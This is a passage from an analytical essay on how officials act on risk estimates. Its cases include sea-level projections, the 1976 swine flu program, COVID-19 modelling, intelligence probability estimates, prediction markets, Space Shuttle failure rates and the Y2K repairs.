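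The methods are not independent, because the experts had read the modeling studies, and one of them, Rob DeConto, had helped build the main model of ice-cliff collapse. The experts also gave a wider range for a given amount of warming than a similar exercise had in 2012. Bamber and colleagues attribute this to better understanding, because researchers had discovered more ways for ice to be lost. New data narrowed the possible paths of the asteroid 2024 YR4 within weeks, but an official who waited for more research on ice sheets could have ended up with a less certain answer.

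The IPCC's 2021 report handled the disagreement by publishing two sets of projections. The medium-confidence set came from two large projects that compared many ice-sheet models. The low-confidence set also included the expert judgment and a single Antarctic model in which ice cliffs collapse. For each set, the report gave the lowest of the low figures and the highest of the high ones. If one method put the 83rd percentile at 100 cm and another at 160 cm, the report gave 160 cm. The upper figure for Greenland in the low-confidence set, 59 cm, appears to come almost directly from the experts' 60 cm.

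The IPCC gave low confidence to the cliff model as well as the expert judgment, so it did not mark the expert judgment down simply for being a judgment. Evidence about cliff collapse was limited, and researchers disagreed about it. The same concern applied to other processes that the experts may have had in mind. For the years after 2150, the IPCC gave low confidence to every ice-sheet projection, including the modeled ones. Even so, it left the expert judgment out of the set it calls "likely." Kopp worked on the expert study, the IPCC chapter and the later review, so this account of the reasons is first-hand but not independent.

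### What coastal planners used

In 2019, New Jersey's scientific panel combined the expert judgment with more conventional projections, much as the IPCC did two years later, so the upper figures in the panel's main table came from the experts. The state's environment department later advised people to plan around either the middle figure or a higher one with less than a 17% or 5% chance of being exceeded, depending on how much risk they could tolerate.

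California and New York City instead added a worst case with no probability attached, taken from a US government estimate that the sea could plausibly rise by as much as 2.5 m by 2100. California's 2018 guidance recommended the 83rd percentile of ordinary projections for decisions where an error would do little harm, and the worst case where people could tolerate almost no risk. Under that guidance, planners would use different numbers for a beach parking lot and a power station on the same shore. The British government's advisers had developed a similar worst case in 2009 for contingency planning.

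Maryland's panel was more cautious. An early draft had put both the better-established projections and those from an ice-cliff model in tables, but the authors worried that readers would miss the difference in confidence. The panel kept the better-established projections in its main table and moved the ice-cliff projections to the text below. Again, one modeled estimate lost prominence to another.

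The IPCC's 2019 Special Report on the Ocean and Cryosphere in a Changing Climate gives a reason for planning this way. People who can easily adapt an investment later often prefer the "likely" range, while those planning critical infrastructure also look at higher figures, including those from expert elicitation. For a hospital, flooding because the estimate was too low is worse than building more protection than needed. Planners can also build in stages and raise a wall if the sea rises faster than expected.

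Some researchers doubt that expert probabilities are sound enough for planning. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* gives the argument that experts tend to be overconfident and are hard to test on events that have never happened. Some scientists go further and argue that expert knowledge about ice sheets fits too many probability distributions to single one out. A worst case without a probability avoids that problem, but it leaves planners to decide how much to spend guarding against an unlikely flood.

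These documents are guidance, and Kopp and colleagues say researchers still need to study how such choices affect what people build. Public bodies did, however, accept judged estimates for expensive decisions. In New Jersey and at the IPCC, scientists appointed by the institutions presented the judged estimates alongside model results, so an official who used them didn't have to defend a lone expert's opinion.

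### Why the models have not cut emissions to match

Governments that decide on emissions get the same IPCC chapter as coastal planners, but they have done much less in response. The foreword to the 1979 Charney report warned that "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Carbon dioxide has kept rising. According to Kopp and colleagues, current policies leave emissions significantly above a path consistent with the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming below 2 °C, though well below the very high path. It is hard to say how much climate models did to keep emissions below that very high path, because nobody can observe a world without them.

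Doubts about the source of the numbers can't explain why policymakers treat sea walls and emissions differently, because the source is the same. One difference is who benefits. A city that pays for a higher sea wall gets the protection itself, while a country that pays to cut emissions shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose a country could spend $10 billion on cuts that would prevent $50 billion of damage worldwide, including $1 billion at home. The world would gain $40 billion overall, but the country would lose $9 billion. An agreement under which other countries also made cuts could change that, but a more accurate climate model wouldn't.

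The benefits of cutting emissions also come late. Fox-Kemper and colleagues project a median sea-level rise of 19 cm by 2050 on a low-emissions path and 23 cm on a very high one. By 2100, the figures are 44 cm and 77 cm. A government that makes expensive cuts today could therefore be out of office for decades before anyone sees a clear difference in sea level.

Economists compare such distant benefits with present costs through a discount rate, which reduces the value of a future dollar for each year until it arrives. At 3% a year, preventing $100 of damage in 2100 is worth about $11 in 2026. At 1% it is worth about $48. Two officials can therefore accept the same climate projection and still disagree by a factor of four about how much to spend on preventing the damage, and climate models cannot determine which rate is right.

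Cutting emissions also costs far more than sending an asteroid notice, and the people it would harm, such as coal miners who would lose their jobs, are easier to identify than the people whose houses it would save. If burdensome policies need a stronger public justification, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then emission cuts need an unusually strong one even when good models support them.

How scientists present their findings may also matter. Van der Sluijs and colleagues (2010) argued that the IPCC, in seeking consensus, gave too little attention to scientific and political disagreement, and that this approach held back a full political debate about climate in the Netherlands. That evidence comes from one country, and even a full debate would leave the problem of who pays.

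The IPCC's findings also don't commit anyone to a particular response. Lidskog and Sundqvist, in *Political Context*, describe the panel's aim as being relevant to policy without prescribing it. Governments agreed on a temperature limit in Paris in 2015, but each chooses its own emission cuts. No particular government has to act when projections show the world passing 2 °C, whereas IAWN had to send its notice once the asteroid's probability of impact passed 1%.

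## Pandemic estimates before and during an outbreak

Governments may have only weeks to respond to a new virus, compared with decades for climate change, so epidemics show what officials do when they can't wait for a better estimate. In 1976, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country because its advisers thought a pandemic was possible, though they never told it how likely one was. In 2020, British officials had a calculated worst case of more than half a million deaths but took over three weeks to order a lockdown.

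### The 1976 swine flu decision

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections, and one died. On February 12, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that four of them, including the one who died, had caught a flu virus that normally infects pigs. Specialists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Few people under 50 would have had any immunity. Blood tests suggested as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, but health officials could not find it spreading among people anywhere else.

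Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what happened next from files and interviews, at the request of the next administration's health secretary. On March 10, the committee that advised the CDC on vaccines met to discuss the virus. Most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist who attended, thought it very likely. Nobody gave a number at the meeting, because they regarded such figures as personal judgment and not science. They agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should make enough vaccine for everyone. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of injecting it, but got no answer.

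A numerical probability would have helped in judging whether Ford's $135 million vaccination program was worth its cost. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) collected experts' estimates through the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation, and calculated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if the government did nothing. With a 20% chance of an epidemic, the expected loss would be $1.2 billion, far more than the program's budget. With a 2% chance, the expected loss would be $120 million, less than the budget even if the vaccine prevented all of it. This arithmetic ignores side effects and people who refuse the shot, but it shows that the advisers' private estimates fell on both sides of the break-even point. The paper was published on September 30, the day before vaccinations began.

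The warning also grew stronger as it moved up the government. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memo describing "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. He gave the government about two weeks to decide, because manufacturers needed to secure eggs to grow the vaccine. On March 15, the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, and an aide told him it was unknown. Mathews took that to mean it was above zero, and he thought no official could tell voters after a pandemic that 2% or 5% had seemed too low to act on. Later that morning he wrote to the White House budget director that the indications were that "we will see a return of the 1918 flu virus" and that projections showed a million American deaths.

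Mathews had merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some advisers may have had a separate small probability in mind for each. The chance of a pandemic as deadly as 1918's would be one in 2,500 if both probabilities were 2%, and one in 25 if both were 20%.

On March 24, President Gerald Ford asked a room of scientists, including the polio vaccine developers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, whether to go ahead with the vaccination program. They all raised their hands, and he announced it that afternoon. One of the scientists later regretted not telling him to hold off on injections until they were sure the threat was real. Ford's staff felt they had little choice anyway. One participant in an earlier meeting called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head" because it would leak if Ford turned it down.

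By July, there had been no new outbreak, and most specialists sensed that the odds of a pandemic were falling every week. But nobody had stated a probability that officials could lower. When Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the department's top health official, whether anything had changed, Cooper said that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, and Ford continued the program. Even a rough guess of 10% in March would have given Cooper an estimate to revise. Astronomers had such an estimate for the asteroid 2024 YR4, and they could give the all-clear when new observations cut its impact probability to 0.004%.

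Vaccine makers could not get insurance against lawsuits, and a bill to protect them had little prospect of passing. On August 1, newspapers began reporting deaths from an unknown respiratory disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. The CDC ruled out swine flu on August 5, but the scare had revived the bill, and Ford signed it a week later. Congress acted faster after a few days of reported deaths from another disease than it had during months of expert warnings about swine flu.

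More than 40 million people got the shot between October 1 and December 16, when officials suspended the program. Doctors had found that recipients were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, more often than other people. The risk was about one in 105,000. The pandemic never came, and the next administration replaced Sencer.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defended the decision they had helped make and carry out. They argued that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. They also wrote that the CDC had played down the comparison with 1918 and that Mathews's staff had brought it up. But the first items in Sencer's memo linked the virus to the 1918 pandemic and gave its American death toll as 450,000.

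The absence of a pandemic doesn't prove the estimates wrong, because at odds of 2% to 20% it was the most likely result. Neustadt and Fineberg make a better criticism, that only the decision to manufacture vaccine was urgent, but Sencer tied the decision to inject it to the same deadline. They would have let manufacturing start at once and begun injections only after an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. This would have worked much like the asteroid network's 1% threshold, but with an event as the trigger instead of a probability.

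### What Report 9 added in March 2020

On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London that advised the British government published its ninth report on COVID-19, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The team adapted a flu simulation, using census and commuting data to place individual people in households, schools and workplaces. In the simulation, each infected person passed the virus to about 2.4 others at first. About a third of infections happened at home, a third at school or work and the rest elsewhere. The team assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital care and 0.9% would die, then adjusted the number of early infections until simulated deaths matched the real count up to March 14.

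Some inputs were judgments. The team assumed, based on clinicians' opinion, that half of intensive care patients would die, and also assumed that half of households would comply with quarantine. In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released files that anyone can use to reproduce the main results. An outside code-checking service certified them, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the assumptions were right.

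The team projected that if nobody took any precautions, about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Demand for intensive care would peak at more than 30 times the supply. The team then simulated isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others. This would halve the deaths and cut peak demand by two-thirds, but peak demand would still be eight times what hospitals could handle. Only suppression, which meant making the number of cases shrink, would avoid that. Everyone would have to limit their contacts, possibly for 18 months or more, until there was a vaccine.

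Officials already knew roughly how many people might die. On February 28 they read a briefing, later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), that described a worst case in which 80% of the population caught the virus and up to 1% of those infected died, or as many as 536,000 deaths in a country of about 67 million. Imperial's modelers used nearly the same assumptions in *NPIs summary*, a table of policy options for government advisers, and wrote in Report 9 that their modeling had informed policy in the preceding weeks.

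Some of the most urgent evidence required no simulation. On March 18, the chief medical officer told the prime minister that London's intensive care beds would be full in 15 days, according to another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The city had 800 beds, and a little over 100 of them held COVID-19 patients. That number was doubling every five or six days, so three doublings would bring it to about 800. The forecast gave a specific date, and a minister could check the arithmetic without help and explain it on television.

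The doubling time was uncertain. SPI-M-O (2020), the group of modelers that advised the government, compared simulations from several universities and agreed that the doubling time mattered most. For worst-case planning, the group thought it prudent to assume 3.3 days. At that rate, London's beds would fill in about ten days instead of 15, so the uncertainty affected how soon officials had to act more than whether they had to act.

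Waiting for better data was also much more harmful than it had been for the asteroid. Officials noted that they would not have reliable data on the effect of existing measures for two to three weeks, which would be too late to decide on further ones. If cases double every five days, they grow about sevenfold in two weeks and eighteenfold in three.

Report 9 seems to have added a comparison of policies. In the February briefing, officials had described delaying the epidemic and lowering its peak as a major advantage for hospitals. Ferguson and colleagues showed that even a lower peak would overwhelm them. Officials could see the same problem in government slides, also published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), which estimated that in the worst case England would be short of 780,000 hospital beds with no measures and 328,000 with two measures. Sencer's memo had also compared options, including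 a cheaper program, but it gave no probabilities, so Ford's staff could not tell how much safety the extra money bought.

Britain went into lockdown on March 23. Report 9's effect on that decision is hard to judge, because ministers had been seeing Imperial's results for weeks and hospital numbers were also rising. Its effect on American policy is even harder to isolate. The White House issued guidelines on avoiding gatherings the day the report came out, so officials must have been preparing them already.

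The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's main complaint was about delay. It found that the United Kingdom's four governments had done "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It also concluded that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do earlier. Officials had a calculated worst case from February 28, but there was no lockdown until they could also see hospitals filling up.

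### Whether officials trusted the models too much

Critics object first to the comparison with doing nothing. Nobody expected people to behave normally while hospitals filled, and Ferguson and colleagues themselves called that scenario unlikely. The projected 510,000 deaths therefore can't be used to work out how many lives a lockdown law would save, because people would have avoided some contacts without one.

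Ferguson and colleagues acknowledged that suppression would carry enormous social and economic costs, but their analysis left out economic and ethical costs and counted only deaths and hospital beds. *Disease Mitigation Measures in the Control of Pandemic Influenza* (Inglesby, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2006) had already warned that disease mitigation measures could have harmful secondary effects that decision-makers must take into account. An official who compared policies using only the tables from Ferguson and colleagues would naturally favor the one with the fewest deaths, whatever it did to schools or jobs.

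The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025). A writer for UnHerd (2025) disputed this, arguing that it would mean cutting England's first-wave deaths by almost half, whereas the most comprehensive review of studies found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. The inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* records that the head of Britain's statistics regulator wrote to it in February 2026 about how it had presented modeling.

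Defenders of the models reply that the critics treat a conditional statement as a forecast. Government scientists labeled their worst cases "scenarios, not predictions" in *Reasonable Worst-Case Planning Scenario* (2020). A lower death toll after people acted doesn't refute a projection of what would happen if nobody did. The UK recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by the end of 2023, despite lockdowns and vaccines, so a projection of half a million without either was not absurd. Ferguson and colleagues also found that the relative merits of the policies changed little when they varied their assumptions about how contagious and deadly the virus was.

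The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If most people stay home when they see hospitals filling, a legal order adds little, and studies will find that lockdowns had a small effect. The epidemic could still have killed half a million people if everyone had carried on as usual. The critics have a stronger case against the 23,000 figure, which depends on how people would have behaved in one week, than against the decision to act in March. London's hospital figures supported that decision even without Report 9.

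### The yearly chance of a pandemic

Between outbreaks, researchers can use the historical record to estimate how often severe pandemics happen. In 1976, Kilbourne noted that pandemics had come 11 years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and warned that the next was due in 1979. He admitted that this reading was perhaps simplistic. Ferguson and colleagues list 2009 as the year of the next flu pandemic after 1968.

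In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used four centuries of outbreaks to estimate that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu had varied between 0.27% and 1.9% since 1600, and that at today's rate one would occur about every 400 years. They thought the yearly chance of extreme epidemics could as much as triple in the coming decades, as people catch more new diseases from animals. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* puts the yearly chance of a pandemic with an impact like that of COVID-19 at about 2%.

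Governments also make judgmental estimates. In Britain's National Risk Register, officials rate possible disasters by likelihood and impact with help from outside experts. In the 2023 edition, they put the chance of a pandemic within five years at 5% to 25%. The model's 2% yearly chance comes to about 10% over five years, which is within that range.

Neither estimate commits policymakers to a particular response. The British government had listed pandemic flu among the country's gravest risks since its first risk register in 2008. Yet when COVID-19 arrived, ministers relied in part on what the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called "misleading assurances" that the country was ready (The Independent, *Covid inquiry latest*, 2025). Similarly, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, U.S. health officials before 1976 mostly planned after a new virus was detected,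 even though the surgeon general had outlined a framework for the next pandemic in 1960.

Larger sums have tended to follow visible outbreaks. In November 2005, when bird flu was killing people in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic. No new estimate of the yearly risk had prompted the request. An estimate of the yearly chance doesn't give officials a rising patient count, a deadline for deciding, or a measure of how much each possible purchase would reduce the danger. Even an official who accepts the 2% figure has about a 90% chance of finishing a five-year term before the next such pandemic.

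## Cases where judgment moved governments or calculation did not

In 1976, President Ford committed $135 million because of a danger nobody had put a number on. This case and several others are hard to reconcile with the claim that governments discount expert judgment. A few exceptions can't show how often officials act on judgment, but comparing them can help explain why some estimates get a response.

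### Intelligence estimates

Intelligence agencies can rarely calculate what a foreign leader is hiding, so nearly all their warnings are judgments. Governments act on many of them, partly because the agencies have a standing procedure for turning analysts' opinions into an official document. The most formal of these documents in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate. A senior officer oversees the draft, agency representatives argue over the text line by line, and the agencies' heads approve it before it goes to the president and often to Congress. An agency that disagrees can include its dissent.

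Intelligence agencies usually express probabilities in words. A 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, a CIA official who had helped produce it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. His colleagues had all agreed to the phrase, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 1964 he proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant about 75%.

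The current American scale, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets "unlikely" at 20–45%, "likely" at 55–80% and "very likely" at 80–95%. The IPCC sets different ranges for the same words, so an official who reads both kinds of report has to remember two meanings for each word. Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War* quotes Friedman describing such guidelines as "sort of using numbers, sort of not." He thinks they don't prevent misunderstandings, because many people confuse how likely an event is with how confident the analysts are.

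The estimate on Iraq's weapons shows how much damage that confusion can do. Senators asked for it in September 2002, and analysts wrote it in about three weeks. They had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to build one by 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program. Congress authorized force about ten days after receiving the estimate. Inspectors later found that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

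The claim about chemical and biological weapons came without a probability, and a reader could easily take "high confidence" to mean near certainty. Much of the evidence on biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector, who later admitted that he had made up his story. The Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that the public version had also dropped phrases such as "we judge," so that opinions read like facts. Sencer's warning about swine flu had come to sound more certain in much the same way by the time it reached the White House. In their study of nearly 400 declassified estimates, Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that analysts' methods push them to eliminate uncertainty when they should assess it.

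It's less clear that the estimate caused the war. Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, later wrote that the administration had used intelligence publicly to justify a decision it had already made. Only a handful of lawmakers reportedly read past the five-page summary. The estimate probably mattered to Congress mainly because it was the government's official finding, which a member could cite without having studied the evidence.

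The 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden is a clearer case, because the president who received the judgments also ordered the raid. That spring, American analysts were trying to work out whether bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but the evidence also fit a drug dealer, another terrorist or a rich recluse. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2014) reports that the question came up in about 40 intelligence reviews. At a meeting in March, the head of the CIA team put the probability at 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%, most of the others were around 80%, and a few were as low as 30% or 40%. President Barack Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion," and decided that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

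Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range like this always implies a single number. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble, and one urn holds 40 red marbles out of 100 while another holds 80. If you can't tell the urns apart, your chance of winning is 60%. Anyone who treats it as lower is giving the worse urn extra weight without a reason. In a radio interview on WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama had done something like this, because calling the odds a coin flip gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. Friedman would have given the president a weighted average and a separate statement of how confident people were in it.

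There were fair reasons for Obama to discount the analysts' estimates, though. The analysts had all worked from much the same evidence, so their agreement was weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Friedman's later survey also found that national security officials tend to be overconfident.

The disagreement over whether bin Laden was in the compound may not have changed the decision. If a 40% chance was enough to justify a raid, then 50% and 80% both led to the same order, just as every estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 at its peak was above the 1% threshold. Waiting was also riskier than it had been for Bush with the Syrian reactor in 2007, because months of surveillance had not given the CIA a clear look at the man in the compound and officials worried that the secret would leak.

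Obama also risked a great deal by ordering the raid on a judgmental estimate, one his advisers openly disagreed about. Kay notes in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama knew a failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran may have lost Jimmy Carter a second term. Unlike most officials, though, Obama could order the raid himself and didn't have to defend the estimate in public beforehand.

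### Forecasts that scored well and went unused

If officials distrust judgment because they can't check it, then forecasters with a measured record should find it easier to get their attention. American intelligence agencies tested this with a prediction market, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, the agencies' research arm, opened on their classified network in 2010. People in a prediction market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon sells for 60 cents, the traders put the chance of a test at about 60%. The agencies' market used points instead of money.

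About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on the U.S. intelligence community's prediction market, and researchers later found these forecasts more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. Yet one insider estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ran out in 2020.

From 2010 to 2015, IARPA also paid for a tournament in which members of the public gave probabilities directly. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters, put them in teams and gave more weight to those with the best records. Its forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but no one interviewed later knew of a finished report that had used them.

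For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz asked 25 national security professionals who knew the programs what had gone wrong. Their answers often fit more than one category.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, or no office was in charge of them | 60% |
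| Decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use, or took too much time | 8% |
| People distrusted a method they could not follow | 8% |

The National Intelligence Council, which produces the formal estimates, took over the market for a while but handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system fell outside their research mission. "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," one interviewee said. The market also gave a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's. Another interviewee thought mid-level officials feared the market because it would record their mistakes.

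Several people doubted that more accuracy would have helped. One said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Another believed the designers had made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful," because they asked questions they could score instead of the ones policymakers faced.

Only two of the 25 blamed a method that people couldn't follow. Opaque reasoning probably mattered more than this 8% suggests, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that officials reject numbers whose origins they can't trace. The main question was how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programs, which invites answers about budgets and offices. When asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method, and some wanted to know who the forecasters were. One said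 that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. Most of the interviewees also had some earlier connection to forecasting projects, so they may have been kinder to forecasting than a typical analyst.

The forecasters' advantage may also have been smaller than people claimed. A widely repeated claim was that the best amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%. Leech and Yagudin, in their review for IFP, traced it to an unpublished study that had combined the amateurs' forecasts with a better method than it used for the analysts'. In a fair comparison, the amateurs' 10% lead was not statistically significant. The agencies also anticipated Russia's invasion of Ukraine earlier than the crowd did. They called the risk notable in early December 2021 and later very high, while users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did not put it above 50% until mid-February.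 Leaving the crowd out of intelligence reports may therefore have made the government's forecasts only slightly less accurate, though Samotin and colleagues wanted crowd forecasts only as a supplement to ordinary analysis.

Many interviewees thought one powerful supporter would have been enough. They expected that if crowd forecasts had appeared in the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary the president receives each morning, other offices would have wanted to use them too. Sixty percent favored requiring analysts to mention a crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others expected analysts to treat such a rule as a formality, and one thought only a law would work. In 2025, NASA's planetary defense office had something close to a law, a directive that made it responsible for sending the asteroid notice.

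### The Space Shuttle's two failure rates

Nobody in particular was responsible for the crowd forecasts, but NASA was responsible for the estimates of how often the Space Shuttle would fail, and it also needed the Shuttle to keep flying.

On January 28, 1986, the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A seal in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets had failed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, he pointed out, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

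For years, NASA had access to better-founded estimates of the risk of rocket failure than the ones it used. The White House required a risk analysis before it would approve NASA's planned launches of spacecraft carrying plutonium. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, recounts that the first study to count how often earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed found a rate of about 1 in 40. NASA replaced it with an assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The Air Force reviewed that study, objected that the new figures had "no quantitative justification at all," and concluded from the boosters' track record that the rate was around 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and used 1 in 100,000.

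A second group of outsiders, the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, had no more success with NASA. The panel, which assessed nuclear launches for the White House, put the risk at 1 in 1,000 based on the records of 1,903 launches. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, its members told Congress in March 1986 that they had raised the difference with NASA several times and that it was still unresolved when Challenger flew.

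| Who made the estimate | Basis | Chance that a solid booster fails |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson Space Center | Engineering judgment | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclear safety panel | 1,903 past launches | 1 in 1,000 |
| Air Force | Boosters' track record | about 1 in 100 |
| Range safety officer, as Feynman reports | Nearly 2,900 past launches, 121 failures | 1 in 25, or perhaps 1 in 50 for mature designs |

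These are rates for one booster, and a Shuttle had two, so the chance that a flight would lose one is about double.

NASA's objection to the historical record was partly reasonable. Milton Silveira, its chief engineer, said the old figures ignored improvements in design and the extra safety margins on rockets that carried people. Feynman also thought the raw record was too pessimistic, because it included new rockets whose faults engineers had not yet fixed. He wrote that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Silveira described 1 in 100,000 as a "design objective," so NASA had been using a target as an estimate.

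NASA also distrusted probability calculations because an analysis during the Apollo program had put the chance of success at less than 5%. Its administrator feared that publishing such numbers would do irreparable harm. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that analysts had assumed a pessimistic failure rate for each part, and that these errors compounded when they combined the parts. After Apollo landed six crews on the Moon, NASA managers concluded that the method was worthless.

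For the Shuttle, NASA told analysts to treat its own experts' opinions as data, and the experts gave the boosters a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis. The studies then put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about one in several thousand per flight. Officials who saw only the result would have taken it for a calculation, although its most important input was a guess by people whose program depended on the answer. After the accident, some people at NASA still resisted formal risk analysis because they considered it too "subjective."

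Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, there was a 22% chance of at least one loss in 25 flights. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, there was a 0.025% chance. A single accident can't establish a rate, but a loss within 25 flights was nearly 900 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on the managers'.

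Jones thinks politics explains why NASA preferred the lower figure. Apollo had money and strong support in Congress, while the Shuttle was unpopular and often close to cancellation, so NASA had promised cheap and frequent flights and hoped to reach 24 a year by 1990. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, that schedule would have destroyed a Shuttle about every four years, which no administrator could have defended to Congress. This pressure could have affected the managers even if they weren't lying. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the launch decision for years, concluded that they sincerely believed they were following the rules and had gradually come to see damaged seals as normal.

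The accident changed the official estimate of Shuttle risk. An independent study that NASA had to commission before launching the plutonium-powered Galileo probe gave a median estimate of 1 in 78 for a Shuttle failure. A 1995 study put the risk between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. Over the whole program, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. A later NASA safety study, quoted from Florida Today by Pearlman (2011), put the risk of disaster in the early years higher, at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. If that is right, NASA had about a 7% chance of getting through the 24 flights before the Challenger accident without losing a crew.

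After the Challenger accident, NASA also canceled a plan to carry a liquid-fueled Centaur rocket in the Shuttle's cargo bay in 1986. An Air Force report had called the combination a "veritable bomb," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Launch of Deep-Space Payloads in Limbo*, but NASA kept the plan until the accident.

Better risk estimates did not resolve every safety problem at NASA. In the early 1990s, the agency paid for a study of the tiles that protected the Shuttle from heat as it returned to Earth. The study found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors knew where to look first. It also traced part of the risk to insulation that came loose from the external fuel tank and hit the tiles. Paté-Cornell and Dillon noted in 2001 that separate NASA centers still managed the tank and the tiles. Two years later, a piece of the tank's insulation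 broke the heat shield on Columbia's left wing, and all seven astronauts aboard died.

### The year-2000 computer problem

Governments and companies also spent heavily in the late 1990s to fix the Y2K bug, though nobody had a sound estimate of the probability that it would cause serious harm. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate a pension, reject a payment or shut down. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that the country would spend about $100 billion on repairs, most of it in private firms.

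Edward Yardeni, a prominent Wall Street economist, put the chance that the Y2K bug would cause a severe global recession at 70%. But an agency didn't need to believe him to see that it had a problem, because its staff could set the clock on a test computer forward to January 1, 2000. This test showed whether the agency's own systems worked, though not how much damage there would be across the economy.

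The repair was also clear, if tedious. Programmers had to find the dates in old code, rewrite them and test the result. In February 1998, President Bill Clinton set up a council to coordinate federal repairs, and the White House budget office told agencies to finish by the end of March 1999. A congressional subcommittee gave them letter grades on their progress. Nobody could put off the start of 2000, and most of the officials in charge would still be in their jobs when it came.

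The incentives were also unusually good. Unlike a country that cuts its emissions, an agency that fixed its payroll system got the benefit itself, and the repairs didn't require anyone to close a factory or give up a right. Because these advantages came together, the case can't show which of them mattered most. It does show that officials will spend heavily without a probability estimate when they can test for the danger themselves and know how to remove it.

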